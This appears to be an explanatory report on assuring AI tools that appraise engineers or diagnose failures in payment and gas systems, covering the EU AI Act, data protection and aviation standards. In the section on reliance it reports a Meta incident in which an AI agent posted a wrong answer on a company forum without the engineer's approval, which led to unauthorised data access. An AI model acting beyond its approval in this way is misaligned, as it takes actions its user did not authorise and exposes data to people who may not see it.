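# Assuring AI decision support for managing engineering teams and diagnosing complex systems

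## What AI decision support does in engineering management and fault diagnosis

AI decision support is software that gives a person a finding, score, forecast or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. In engineering organisations, managers use it to judge how engineers have worked, to choose who takes which task and to predict when a project will finish. Engineers and plant operators use it to find out why a complex technical system, such as a payment network or a gas pipeline, has stopped working properly. The same language model can power both kinds of tool, but almost everything else about them differs, including the data they use, the people who act on their output and the people who are harmed by a mistake.

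Managers now commonly use AI, at least for writing. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported in October 2026 on a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, of whom 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier put the figure at 41%. According to The Business Times' *Go ahead, let AI write your performance review*, an opinion column, managers at Citi draft evaluation reports with AI, and Boston Consulting Group says its own tool cut the time spent writing reviews by 40%. These figures measure uptake and speed, but not the accuracy of the reviews.

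The technical use is called root cause analysis, which means finding the fault that started a failure rather than the symptoms it produced. In a large system, the part that visibly fails is often far from the part at fault. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring failure at Meta in which servers rejected requests and processes kept terminating. The cause might be an upstream service, a burst of traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in an incompatible form. Each possibility called for different evidence and a different repair, so the symptoms alone were not enough to identify the cause or choose a repair.

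### Two running examples

Example A is an invented tool at an invented company with 120 engineers. It reads the ticket system, the code repository, engineers' comments on one another's code, and the staff calendar. It uses these to compute a score for each engineer, propose who should take each new piece of work, draft the yearly appraisals, and forecast a delivery date for each project. Team leads edit and sign the appraisals. The head of engineering sees the scores when she sets pay, and would also see them if the company had to cut jobs.

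Example B, also invented, is a tool that diagnoses failures on a payment platform. It reads logs (time-stamped records of events that programs write), metrics (numbers sampled at intervals, such as an error rate) and traces (records of one request's path through many services). When payments start to fail, the tool returns a short report naming a root cause, and the engineer on call decides how to respond, for example by undoing a software release or moving traffic to the backup site. A variant of the same tool runs at a gas compressor station, where it reads data from pressure, temperature and vibration sensors and gas detectors. Control-room operators and maintenance crews act on its output and could be injured if it is wrong.

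### Statistical tools and language-model agents

Older diagnostic tools are statistical. At the compressor station, such a tool might learn from months of healthy running how pressure, temperature and vibration normally move together, and raise an alarm when they stop. Another kind uses past faults that engineers have labelled to classify each new disturbance. In *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, Li and Groth (2026) credit this work with separating the detection of abnormal operation from the classification of faults, and both from diagnosis itself. They add that most of the methods were limited to detection or to single faults and did little to trace a root cause.

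Deep neural networks later automated much of the choice of which signal features matter, and graph methods added a map of how components affect one another. With either approach, a model can still give the right fault label for a bad reason, which is the weakness that worries Li and Groth most. Suppose that bearing faults at the station have mostly occurred in summer, when the machines run harder. A model that has in effect learned to recognise summer will score well on the station's records but may miss a bearing that fails in January.

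Delivery forecasting also has a fairly simple statistical tradition. Suppose a team in Example A has 60 tickets left and has closed between four and nine a week, with the counts spread evenly over that range. A program picks one of those past weeks at random, subtracts its count from the tickets remaining, and repeats until none are left. It runs this simulation ten thousand times. About 85% of the runs finish within ten weeks, but only about 42% finish within nine, so a manager who promises nine weeks will more likely than not miss the date. Anyone can check the arithmetic and see what it leaves out, such as a key engineer going on leave in week three.

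A language-model agent instead runs a language model in a loop with access to other software. The model picks a query, uses the result to pick the next one, and eventually writes up a conclusion. In Example B, an alert might report failing card payments at 14:02. The agent queries error rates by service and finds that the authorisation service is timing out. It looks up recent changes, finds a new configuration from 13:55, and checks whether servers still on the old configuration are also failing. If they are healthy, it reports the new configuration as the likely cause and links each step to the data behind it.

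The main argument for agents is that they can work through a sequence like that without anyone writing it down in advance. Ghosh and colleagues write that alerts, dashboards and scripted checks work well when a team has anticipated the failure, but cannot generate a new query once the evidence has ruled out the expected path. The flexibility of agents also leads to errors that a threshold alarm cannot make. An agent may treat the empty result of a timed-out query as proof that a symptom is absent, or mistake last month's incident for evidence about today's. The finished report reads just as fluently with these errors as without them.

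An agent in Example A reads a year of tickets and review comments and writes an appraisal. The appraisal isn't calculated from a formula, so an engineer who disagrees with it has less to check than one who disputes a count of closed tickets. The two generations of tool are often used together, since an agent can call a statistical detector as one of its sources.

### Reliance, and how advice does harm

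Reliance means acting on a tool's output without doing the work to confirm it independently. The engineer on call in Example B relies on the tool if she undoes the release it names and checks nothing else. If she first compares servers with and without that release, she relies on it less. Some reliance is necessary for the tool to be useful, because a diagnosis that someone must repeat from scratch saves no time.

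An incident at Meta suggests that AI advice can cause harm even when a person decides whether to act on it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, an employee followed it, and for almost two hours Meta employees had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta's spokesperson said that nobody mishandled user data, that the agent did nothing except respond, that the employee knew a bot had written the response, and that other checks would have prevented the incident. Even if all of this is true, the employee's reliance on the answer was misplaced, because a visible disclaimer did not lead to those checks.

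Competent people skip checks because they are short of time and because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. In an incident, a bad answer can do more harm than no answer. Ghosh and colleagues point out that responders keep investigating after an unresolved result, whereas plausible but unsupported guidance draws their attention to the wrong place and delays the repair.

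In management the influence is harder to see, because a score mostly affects which people a manager looks at. Suppose the head of engineering in Example A has to cut ten jobs and asks for the thirty lowest scores. She reads those thirty files carefully and decides each case herself, so she could truthfully say that a person made every decision. But she never opened the other ninety files, because the tool's scores kept them off the list.

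### What a wrong answer costs

On 27 February 2025 the European Central Bank's payment systems failed for most of a working day. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reconstructs the events. The system for settling securities trades went down shortly after eight in the morning, and the system for large payments between banks followed two hours later. Crisis managers blamed the database that the two systems share. Switching to the backup would have copied any database error across, so the systems stayed offline while staff searched transactions for the mistake. The ECB did not establish until the afternoon that a piece of hardware was defective. The switch to the backup began shortly before four, and settlement resumed at six.

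The outage blocked welfare payments to more than 15,000 people in Greece, most of them elderly and poor, along with many salaries and pensions in Austria. People made the wrong diagnosis, and Reuters mentions no AI, but an engineer who followed a wrong report from the tool in Example B would lose hours in much the same way. Business Day's *ECB’s multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025) quotes an ECB statement promising measures to "allow an earlier identification of the root cause", which is what vendors of diagnostic tools offer.

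A wrong diagnosis at the compressor station can get people hurt. If a gas alarm goes off in the compressor building and the tool wrongly attributes it to a drifting detector, a technician could go in to replace the detector while a seal is leaking gas into the room.

An engineer who is wrongly assessed can lose pay, work or a job. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over layoffs of about 8,000 people. The plaintiffs believe the selection used keystroke and activity monitoring, dashboards of how much each person used AI, and performance rankings that an algorithm helped produce (Ortutay and Olson, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, 2026). They argue that people on medical or parental leave cannot build up such scores, so the process counted their absence against them. Meta rejects the claims, and its spokesperson said that such decisions "were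 and are made by people, not AI" (Los Angeles Times, *Meta accused of using AI to pick employees with medical conditions*, 2026).

The mechanism the plaintiffs describe can operate without malice and with very little AI. In Example A, an engineer who closes ten tickets a month and takes five months' leave ends the year with 70, while a colleague who works at the same rate ends with 120. Dividing by months worked corrects for the missing months, but not for the slower weeks of handing over and catching up before and after the leave.

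A wrong diagnosis is also easier to discover than an unfair appraisal. A misdiagnosed payment system usually stays broken, so people keep looking for the cause. An unfair appraisal leaves no comparable sign of error. The engineer gets a smaller rise or leaves the company. If the engineer leaves, the company's records show a low score followed by a departure, which seems to confirm the score.

In both uses, only some of the damage can be repaired. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* reports that William Orrick, the judge who heard the Meta plaintiffs' request to halt the layoffs, made this distinction in his July order. Arbitration can later restore lost pay, stock and insurance, but not the immigration status of four plaintiffs on company-sponsored visas, who might have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. Orrick ordered Meta to explain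 why it had picked each of the four.

### Ground truth for a fault and for a person

Measuring how often a tool is right requires ground truth, the answer that people accept as correct when they score the tool. Engineers can often establish it for a technical fault. The ECB's fault was a physical component, and the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, recorded the same cause in *On the treatment of settlement fails*. A repair also tests the diagnosis. If undoing a release brings payments back, the release is much more likely to be the cause, and if the failures continue, something else must be causing them. Engineers can also break a test copy of the platform on purpose, a practice known as fault injection, so that they know the cause before the tool runs.

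Some incidents never receive a definitive root-cause label, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, and reports written afterwards mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later. An incident can also have more than one level of cause. The ECB, for example, knew which part had failed while it was still analysing why the part's several backups had not taken over. In industrial plants, Li and Groth note, labelled examples of faults are costly and unevenly spread across fault types, and operators will not damage a working compressor to collect more.

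Evaluating an engineer differs from diagnosing a fault because there is no defective part to find. Companies use indirect measures instead, and counts of activity are the easiest to collect. One such count is the number of tokens (the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models) that an engineer uses. In IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data*, Nis Frome of the company Coderbyte objects that it is possible to "consume lots of tokens without being a very productive engineer".

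The other common substitute is a manager's rating. Testing Example A's scores against last year's ratings measures how closely the tool imitates last year's managers. If those managers marked down people who had been on leave, a tool that agrees with them perfectly will do so too. Managers in Singapore also find it difficult to tell whose thinking lies behind the work they are evaluating and how much of it AI did, according to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026). Once managers draft reviews with AI, next year's ratings may be partly AI output, so the test would compare one tool with another.

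Some things in Example A can be checked, such as whether a delivery forecast was right, although a team can always drop features to meet the date. Assignments are harder to check because the company sees how the chosen engineer did but never how the others would have done.

### What has to stand behind the advice

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. The use matters because the tool at the compressor station might be good enough to suggest which instrument an operator should look at first, but far from good enough to clear a technician to enter the building.

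Part of the evidence comes from validation, which tests whether a tool does what its users need in real use. A vendor's demonstration on tidy data does not validate Example B, because its users need an answer at three in the morning with half the metrics missing. Validating Example A requires testing it on people who had unusual years, including those who took leave, changed teams or spent months helping colleagues.

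Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data, versions, steps and people behind it. The Meta case depends on it. Orrick refused to halt the layoffs for the group as a whole, but he did not decide whether the claims were sound. He said he might reconsider if the parties brought evidence on "whether and how AI was used", according to Outlook Business' *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims*. Without good records, neither the company nor its employees can easily prove whether managers made the decisions.

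Human oversight covers the arrangements that let a competent person understand, question, override or stop the system. A person's sign-off alone is not enough. The engineer on call needs access to the data behind the report and the authority to reject it, and a team lead in Example A needs time to read the work being appraised as well as the draft appraisal.

No single standard covers both uses. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, specifically covers systems that evaluate workers or allocate their tasks. Much of the thinking on diagnosis in hazardous plants comes from reliability and safety engineering, which gives little guidance on appraisals. A company that runs both tools has to draw its requirements from several sources. For some of Example A's functions, especially scoring people, it will find rules about process and fairness but no agreed measure of a correct answer.

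## Finding out which legal duties apply

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those whose intended purpose appears on one of the Act's lists. A company therefore has to classify each tool to find out which duties apply. Example A is mostly high-risk. Example B's classification depends on whether the tool works on payments or gas.

In May the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which apply the lists to many concrete systems. The Commission describes them as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It had not adopted a final version as of 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed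 the Act's high-risk duties and rewrote its definition of a safety component, so part of the draft interprets wording that has since changed.

### The classification procedure

The procedure starts with a written statement of the tool's intended purpose. Under the Act, this is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer uses it. A company that builds Example A for its own managers is both. If a vendor's product demonstration shows a manager ranking staff, the vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by excluding that use in its terms of service. If a provider presents a general-purpose tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would also count those uses as intended.

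A company can also become a provider without developing any software. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists several ways, including using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose and creating an agent for performance management. An engineering manager who sets up the company's chat assistant to rate her team may therefore have made the company a provider. The Omnibus obliges the original supplier to help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company should read the supplier's terms before it builds anything, because it could end up with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them.

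Next, the company should compare the tool's use with Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure (point 2) and employment (point 4), and only the uses it names within each area count. A tool can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, which matters for the compressor station. At this stage the company should also check whether the Act prohibits the tool. Since February 2025, for instance, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tool that appraised engineers by detecting stress in their voices during incident calls would be unlawful.

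If the purpose is on the list, the provider can test it against the four exemptions in Article 6(3). They cover performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already completed, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. Meeting one is enough, but the Commission reads them narrowly. Sorting files into fixed folders is procedural, while labelling them as more or less useful is not. A tool that gives a decision-maker the relevant rules does preparatory work, but it goes beyond preparation if it recommends an outcome in the individual case. A pattern detector may flag that a completed decision departs from earlier ones, but a person then has to review the difference properly.

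The last check is for profiling, which rules out all four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and the Commission names performance at work as one of these aspects. Doing this check early makes sense because a tool that scores named engineers will fail it whatever else it does. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database.

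### What counts as managing workers

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems for making decisions about the terms of work, promotion or termination, for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or for monitoring or evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

The Commission interprets "decisions" by their effect. Failing to promote someone can count, as can a decision that a manager formally makes while relying significantly on the system's output. Terms of work include pay, hours and leave. Termination includes redundancy and an AI-driven choice not to renew a fixed-term contract. Ordinary arrangements, such as seating or when people take lunch within a shift, are too minor to count.

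Monitoring and evaluation count even if they never affect pay. A system is covered if it counts completed tasks, measures output speed, or generates appraisals for an employee's file. Systems are exempt if an employer uses them exclusively to meet an outside legal obligation, for medical or safety reasons, or to protect its property. Security logs of who opened which code repository could be exempt on that basis, but not once a manager starts using them to see who works late.

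For task allocation, the draft separates traits of the worker from neutral facts that prevent someone from doing the job. Past speed, reliability metrics and performance ratings count as traits. One of the Commission's examples is a system that decides which outside lawyers get work by ranking them on their response times and on ratings from a company's in-house counsel. Allocating work by the availability that workers have entered in a scheduling tool is not covered, nor is allocating it by a permit or professional accreditation that the task requires. The reason for the distinction is that assignments affect careers, since someone who gets only repetitive work has little to show when a promotion comes up.

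The exempted examples in employment are more modest. One tool alerts a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to expire but makes no suggestions. Another checks anonymised data on past hiring decisions for bias. Such an audit is not exempt if it also evaluates the recruiters, because that is profiling. By the same reasoning, if the company in Example A used a tool to check anonymised past ratings for a penalty on people who took leave, the tool would probably not be high-risk. The exemption would not apply if the tool also named the team leads who rate most harshly.

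### Example A, feature by feature

| Feature of Example A | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each engineer | High-risk | It evaluates performance, and profiling rules out an exemption |
| Appraisal drafted from tickets and review comments | High-risk | The tool supplies the evaluation before the team lead has made one |
| Language check on an appraisal the team lead has finished | Exempt, if it leaves the judgement alone | It improves completed human work and evaluates nobody |
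| Assignment by past speed or ratings | High-risk | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Assignment by stated availability or a required certificate | Outside point 4(b) | It uses neutral conditions for doing the task |
| Delivery forecast from a whole team's ticket counts | Outside point 4(b) | It predicts when a project will finish |
| Delivery forecast from each engineer's pace | Probably high-risk | It measures individuals on the way to the date |

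Skills will be the hardest case for software teams. Few tickets require a formal permit, but many require someone who knows the authorisation service. If the tool infers that knowledge from what each engineer has written in the repository, the inference is based on the person's past behaviour, so the company should assume that point 4(b) applies. A skills list that engineers maintain themselves is closer to an accreditation, but the Commission has not said it would treat the two alike.

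Data about availability can also be a problem. A calendar entry showing that an engineer is on leave next week is a neutral fact, but a prediction that she will probably be absent, based on last year's sick days, is a judgement about her and may reveal something about her health. Forecasts for very small teams have a similar problem, since the ticket count of a team of one is that person's output.

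The company also has to check how the features connect. Where several modules together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, even if one of them might have been exempt by itself. The same applies to agents that pass work to one another. For example, if the forecasting module calculates how far each engineer has fallen behind plan and sends the figure to the scoring module, the forecasting module becomes part of the high-risk system. To keep it out, the company would have to run it separately and give the scoring, assignment and appraisal modules no access to its output. The rule is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a product into modules that look harmless separately.

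### Why a human decision-maker does not change the class

Classification depends on what the tool is for, so a tool for evaluating engineers is classified the same way whether or not a manager signs the result. The Commission adds that Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If having that oversight took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could avoid all the other requirements by meeting this one.

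A person's role matters when a provider claims an exemption, because it can help show that the tool only tidies or prepares that person's work. In Example A, the head of engineering's role shows that the tool does more than this, because its scores determine whose files she opens before she decides on redundancies. Meta has said that people, not AI, made its layoff decisions. If a company said this in the EU, the statement would not settle how the tools behind those decisions are classified.

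### The safety component test

Diagnostic tools fall under point 2 of Annex III if they meet two conditions. The tool must be a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its user must also be a critical entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has identified under the EU's directive on the resilience of critical services.

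The Commission's draft defines a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm to people or damage to property. Tools that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify. The functions that do qualify include detecting a need for maintenance that, if not carried out, may directly lead to physical harm, and the draft gives the example of a system that detects worn parts. Several of its sector examples seem to contradict this.

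| Rule or example in the draft | Safety component? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: detecting maintenance needs whose neglect may directly lead to physical harm | Yes | It is one of the listed safety functions |
| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems keep working independently |
| Predictive maintenance for roads | No | It is one precaution among several and not essential |
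| Recognising heavy loads on weak bridges | Yes | If it fails, a possible collapse may go unnoticed |
| Grid anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Grid anomaly detection that warns the control centre of outages | No | It adds to the operator's options and does not act by itself |

Asking what still protects people when the tool is wrong resolves much of the conflict. The Commission tells assessors to take account of backup systems that could prevent the harm. A pipeline with working relief valves and automatic shutdown has such protection, so a missed maintenance prediction costs money but should not hurt anyone. If the operator has stopped its regular inspections because it now uses the tool to decide when to inspect, a missed prediction can leave a worn part in service with no other check to detect it, and the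 maintenance rule would apply.

This reading leaves some inconsistencies unresolved. The Commission observes that the bridge tool is also an extra precaution, yet the draft includes it. The two grid tools do nearly the same job and differ mostly in how the draft describes them. The draft also excludes the second partly because an operator decides what to do, which fits poorly with the principle that a human decision-maker does not change the class.

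The amended Act is a firmer starting point. Under the Omnibus, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency or quality control do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The draft's list of functions therefore looks too narrow, because a tool without a protective purpose can still qualify if its failure creates such a danger. An operator who relies on one of the excluding examples should also test it against the Act's wording.

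### Both variants of Example B

The payment tool is not high-risk under point 2. The Commission's list for digital infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points and electronic communications, but not payments. Even if a payment company also ran a data centre as a critical entity, the tool would not protect anyone from physical harm. Late pensions and salaries, like those after the European Central Bank's outage, are serious but do not count as physical harm or damage. The Commission also excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, which are similar to a tool that explains why card payments fail. Financial firms still have duties under other laws, notably the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.

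The payment tool can still become high-risk under point 4(b). Its reports may show which engineer released the faulty configuration. If managers use those reports in appraisals, or if Example A uses them to compute its scores, the payment tool is helping to evaluate people.

At the compressor station, the sector condition is easier to meet because gas transmission and storage are both listed. The operator will know whether its member state has identified it as critical, but the vendor may not. The Commission notes that an operator can use its contract to require a product that complies with the high-risk rules, without disclosing whether it has been identified as critical.

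The outcome then depends on the function. One that predicts bearing wear while independent trip systems guard the compressor resembles the pipeline example and probably falls outside the class. One that attributes a gas alarm either to a leak or to a drifting detector can endanger a technician who enters the building after a wrong answer. The company should treat that function as a safety component unless another barrier, such as a mandatory reading from a portable detector, reliably stops anyone from entering based on the tool's answer alone. Because linked modules count as one system, combining both functions in a single report could bring the wear prediction into the class too.

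A manufacturer might also sell the tool as part of the compressor. An AI system sold this way is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where little of the AI Act applies. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres did not move, so the full AI Act may still apply to AI in a compressor or gas detector.

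### The resulting duties and their dates

The provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life;
- use relevant and representative data, and look for bias in them;
- write and maintain the technical documentation;
- build in automatic logging;
- give deployers instructions that include the system's known limits;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
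- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system;
- assess and declare conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system;
- monitor the system in use and report serious incidents.

The deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign competent people to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls suit the purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk;
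- keep the logs under its control;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, and explain its role in certain decisions if they ask.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, including Example A and a safety component at the compressor station. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through the product laws in Annex I. Legal 500 warns companies against planning for another extension, because the legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on when technical standards arrive.

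If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore launch Example A in 2027 to avoid the duties at first. The exemption might not last, because suppliers often replace language models and a new model could well count as a significant design change. The employer would then have to meet all the duties for a tool it had built without them in mind, and Data Protection Report notes that documentation is harder to compile after development.

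One lighter duty already applies to both examples, whatever their class. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, though the Omnibus clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Data protection and works councils

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies to Example A today. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and a pay decision may. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the engineer can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis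 at work because few employees feel free to refuse.

Because of the word "solely", having a human decision-maker matters here in a way it does not under the AI Act, but that person's signature may not be enough. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned loans, but the same reasoning would put the employer in Example A at risk if the head of engineering almost always followed the scores. A system that evaluates staff this extensively will usually also need a data protection impact assessment before it starts.

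Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a company, also have rights, which vary by country. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical equipment for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they cannot agree. The courts apply this rule to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer wants it for. The payment tool in Example B could therefore need the council's agreement if it records who released which change, even though its intended purpose keeps it out of the AI Act's high-risk class. In France, employers must consult the employees' committee before introducing new technology.

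The AI Act leaves these rights in place and allows member states to protect workers further. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that Germany has made its Federal Network Agency the Act's central supervisor.

### California and Colorado

California regulates automated employment decisions through two sets of rules. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have confirmed that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems, including those that only help a person decide. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count for or against them in a dispute. These regulations apply to an employer that uses Example A for pay or layoffs, even if a manager makes every decision.

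The state's privacy regulations, adopted in September 2025, by contrast cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making on matters such as pay, promotion, work assignment and termination. Covered businesses have until 1 January 2027 to start giving notice before use, answering requests for access and, with exceptions, letting people opt out. Human involvement takes a system outside these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The head of engineering may meet that test for the thirty files she reads, but it is much harder to say that she met it for the ninety people the tool spared, whose files she did not read.

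Colorado's law has been less stable. Its 2024 AI act set out duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, carry out impact assessments, give notices and offer a chance to appeal when a system plays a substantial part in employment decisions. In 2025 legislators moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on substantive changes. An employer with staff in Colorado should work from the current statute and start date, because guides from 2024 and 2025 may describe duties that no longer apply.

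### Objections from employers and workers

Employers mainly object to breadth and cost. Under the draft, a dashboard that counts closed tickets and never affects anyone's pay can fall into the same class as a tool that selects people for redundancy. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, argues that existing law deals with AI at work and that new rules would add to the burden. The preamble to the Omnibus partly accepts the complaint about cost, saying that late standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated management, partly because its notice requirements would have applied to businesses using innocuous tools.

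Employers consider the rules excessive, but worker representatives think they leave gaps. The European Trade Union Confederation has called for a separate directive on algorithmic management, arguing that the AI Act is product law and gives workers too little say over how employers use these systems. The exemption procedure supports their case, because providers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. The public register must still show which exemption a provider claims, but the Omnibus removed the short summary of the provider's reasons. An engineer who suspects that her employer's tool should be high-risk therefore can't look up those reasons, although authorities can ask for the full assessment.

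The employers' point about breadth is strongest for tools whose output only the engineer can see. It is weaker for scores that managers can see, because even a dashboard with no official role can influence whom they consider for promotion or layoff. The postponement gives employers another year to appraise people with such tools before the high-risk duties begin. During that year, workers in the EU have to rely on data protection law, discrimination law and whatever their works council can negotiate.

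## Choosing the engineering standards to follow

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but it sets no figure for either, and its high-risk duties do not normally apply to the payment tool in Example B. A company therefore has to use engineering standards to decide what evidence to collect. Aviation, functional safety and the nuclear industry have each worked out how to justify trusting equipment whose failure can kill people. In all three, the amount of evidence depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and whether anything else would catch the mistake. Management standards cover how an organisation runs its AI work.

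A payment company has no duty to follow an aviation standard. It can still borrow from one, provided it knows which parts transfer.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Its AI framework sorts systems by how much authority people give them. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, describes four levels, from background analysis to advanced automation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the agency's latest draft guidance, explains how the upper three are subdivided. The right-hand column below applies these levels to Example B.

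| Level | Division of work | Example B at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses data with no direct user and no link to a decision | It cleans up sensor data before storage |
| 1A | The AI sharpens what a person perceives | It groups related alerts on one screen |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose what to do | It names a likely cause and suggests undoing a release |
| 2A | The AI acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | It undoes the release while the engineer watches |
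| 2B | The AI and the person pursue a shared goal as a team | They split the investigation and the repair between them |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person steps in when alerted | It moves traffic to the backup site and pages the engineer if that fails |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no person involved | It does the same with nobody on call |

Both examples are Level 1 because a person makes each decision. The level reflects formal authority, which can differ a lot from influence. The scores in Example A are still Level 1 even when they determine whose files the head of engineering opens.

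A separate scale measures how much damage a failure could do. Aircraft systems use the development assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Air traffic software has a similar scale. The developer of a more critical system has to produce deeper evidence.

A higher AI level requires further work. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, mark some ethics objectives as starting at Level 1 and others only at Level 2. At Level 3 the developer also has to replace the person who would have been monitoring the AI, for example with a remote operator who responds to alerts or an independent monitoring system.

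A tool can therefore rank low on one scale and high on the other. The gas-alarm function at the compressor station only gives advice, which puts it at Level 1, but a wrong answer could kill a technician. A company that looked only at the AI level would ask for far too little evidence.

The framework has four parts. Every developer completes the trustworthiness analysis in full, describing the system and then assessing its safety, security and ethics. The depth of the other three parts depends on the AI level and the severity of failure. AI assurance provides evidence that the developer built the system properly. Human factors work, which the latest draft calls human-centred design, ensures that people can understand the output and intervene. Safety risk mitigation deals with the dangers of automation that runs with little or no direct oversight.

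Most of the new ideas are in AI assurance. Engineers can trace each piece of code in conventional aviation software back to a requirement, but they cannot do this for a trained model because its behaviour comes from data. EASA instead requires a precise description of the conditions the system can handle, called the operational domain, and a more detailed one for the AI component. The developer then has to show that the training data represent those conditions and that the model performs well on data it was not trained on.

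For the compressor station, the description might list the pressure range, outdoor temperatures, number of machines running and the sensors that may drop out. If the developer had no data from restarts after maintenance, such a restart would fall outside the domain and the tool should give no diagnosis. On the payment platform, a service launched last week would also fall outside the domain.

The draft would also let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the developer shows that the system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could gather some of their evidence in "shadow operations", running the system on real operations to see how it performs. A company could use shadow operations for Example B straight away. Lowering the assurance level is risky to copy without a regulator, because the company would be deciding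 for itself whether it had earned the reduction.

EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific regulators also has a rule for AI tools that organisations use in their own work. If people fully and independently verify a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its role. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, EASA wants qualification in proportion to the risk. The engineer on call can confirm that undoing a release fixed the payments, but this isn't full verification, because she still doesn't know whether the tool missed a second fault.

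The framework gives little guidance on methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but has issued no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Defining the operational domain and tracing it down to an individual neural network remains particularly difficult. The framework also doesn't include a pass mark for diagnosis.

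None of this AI material is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with draft specifications for meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements in aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation, had not yet been published either. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled consultation on the second proposal for 2026 and decisions on both for 2027.

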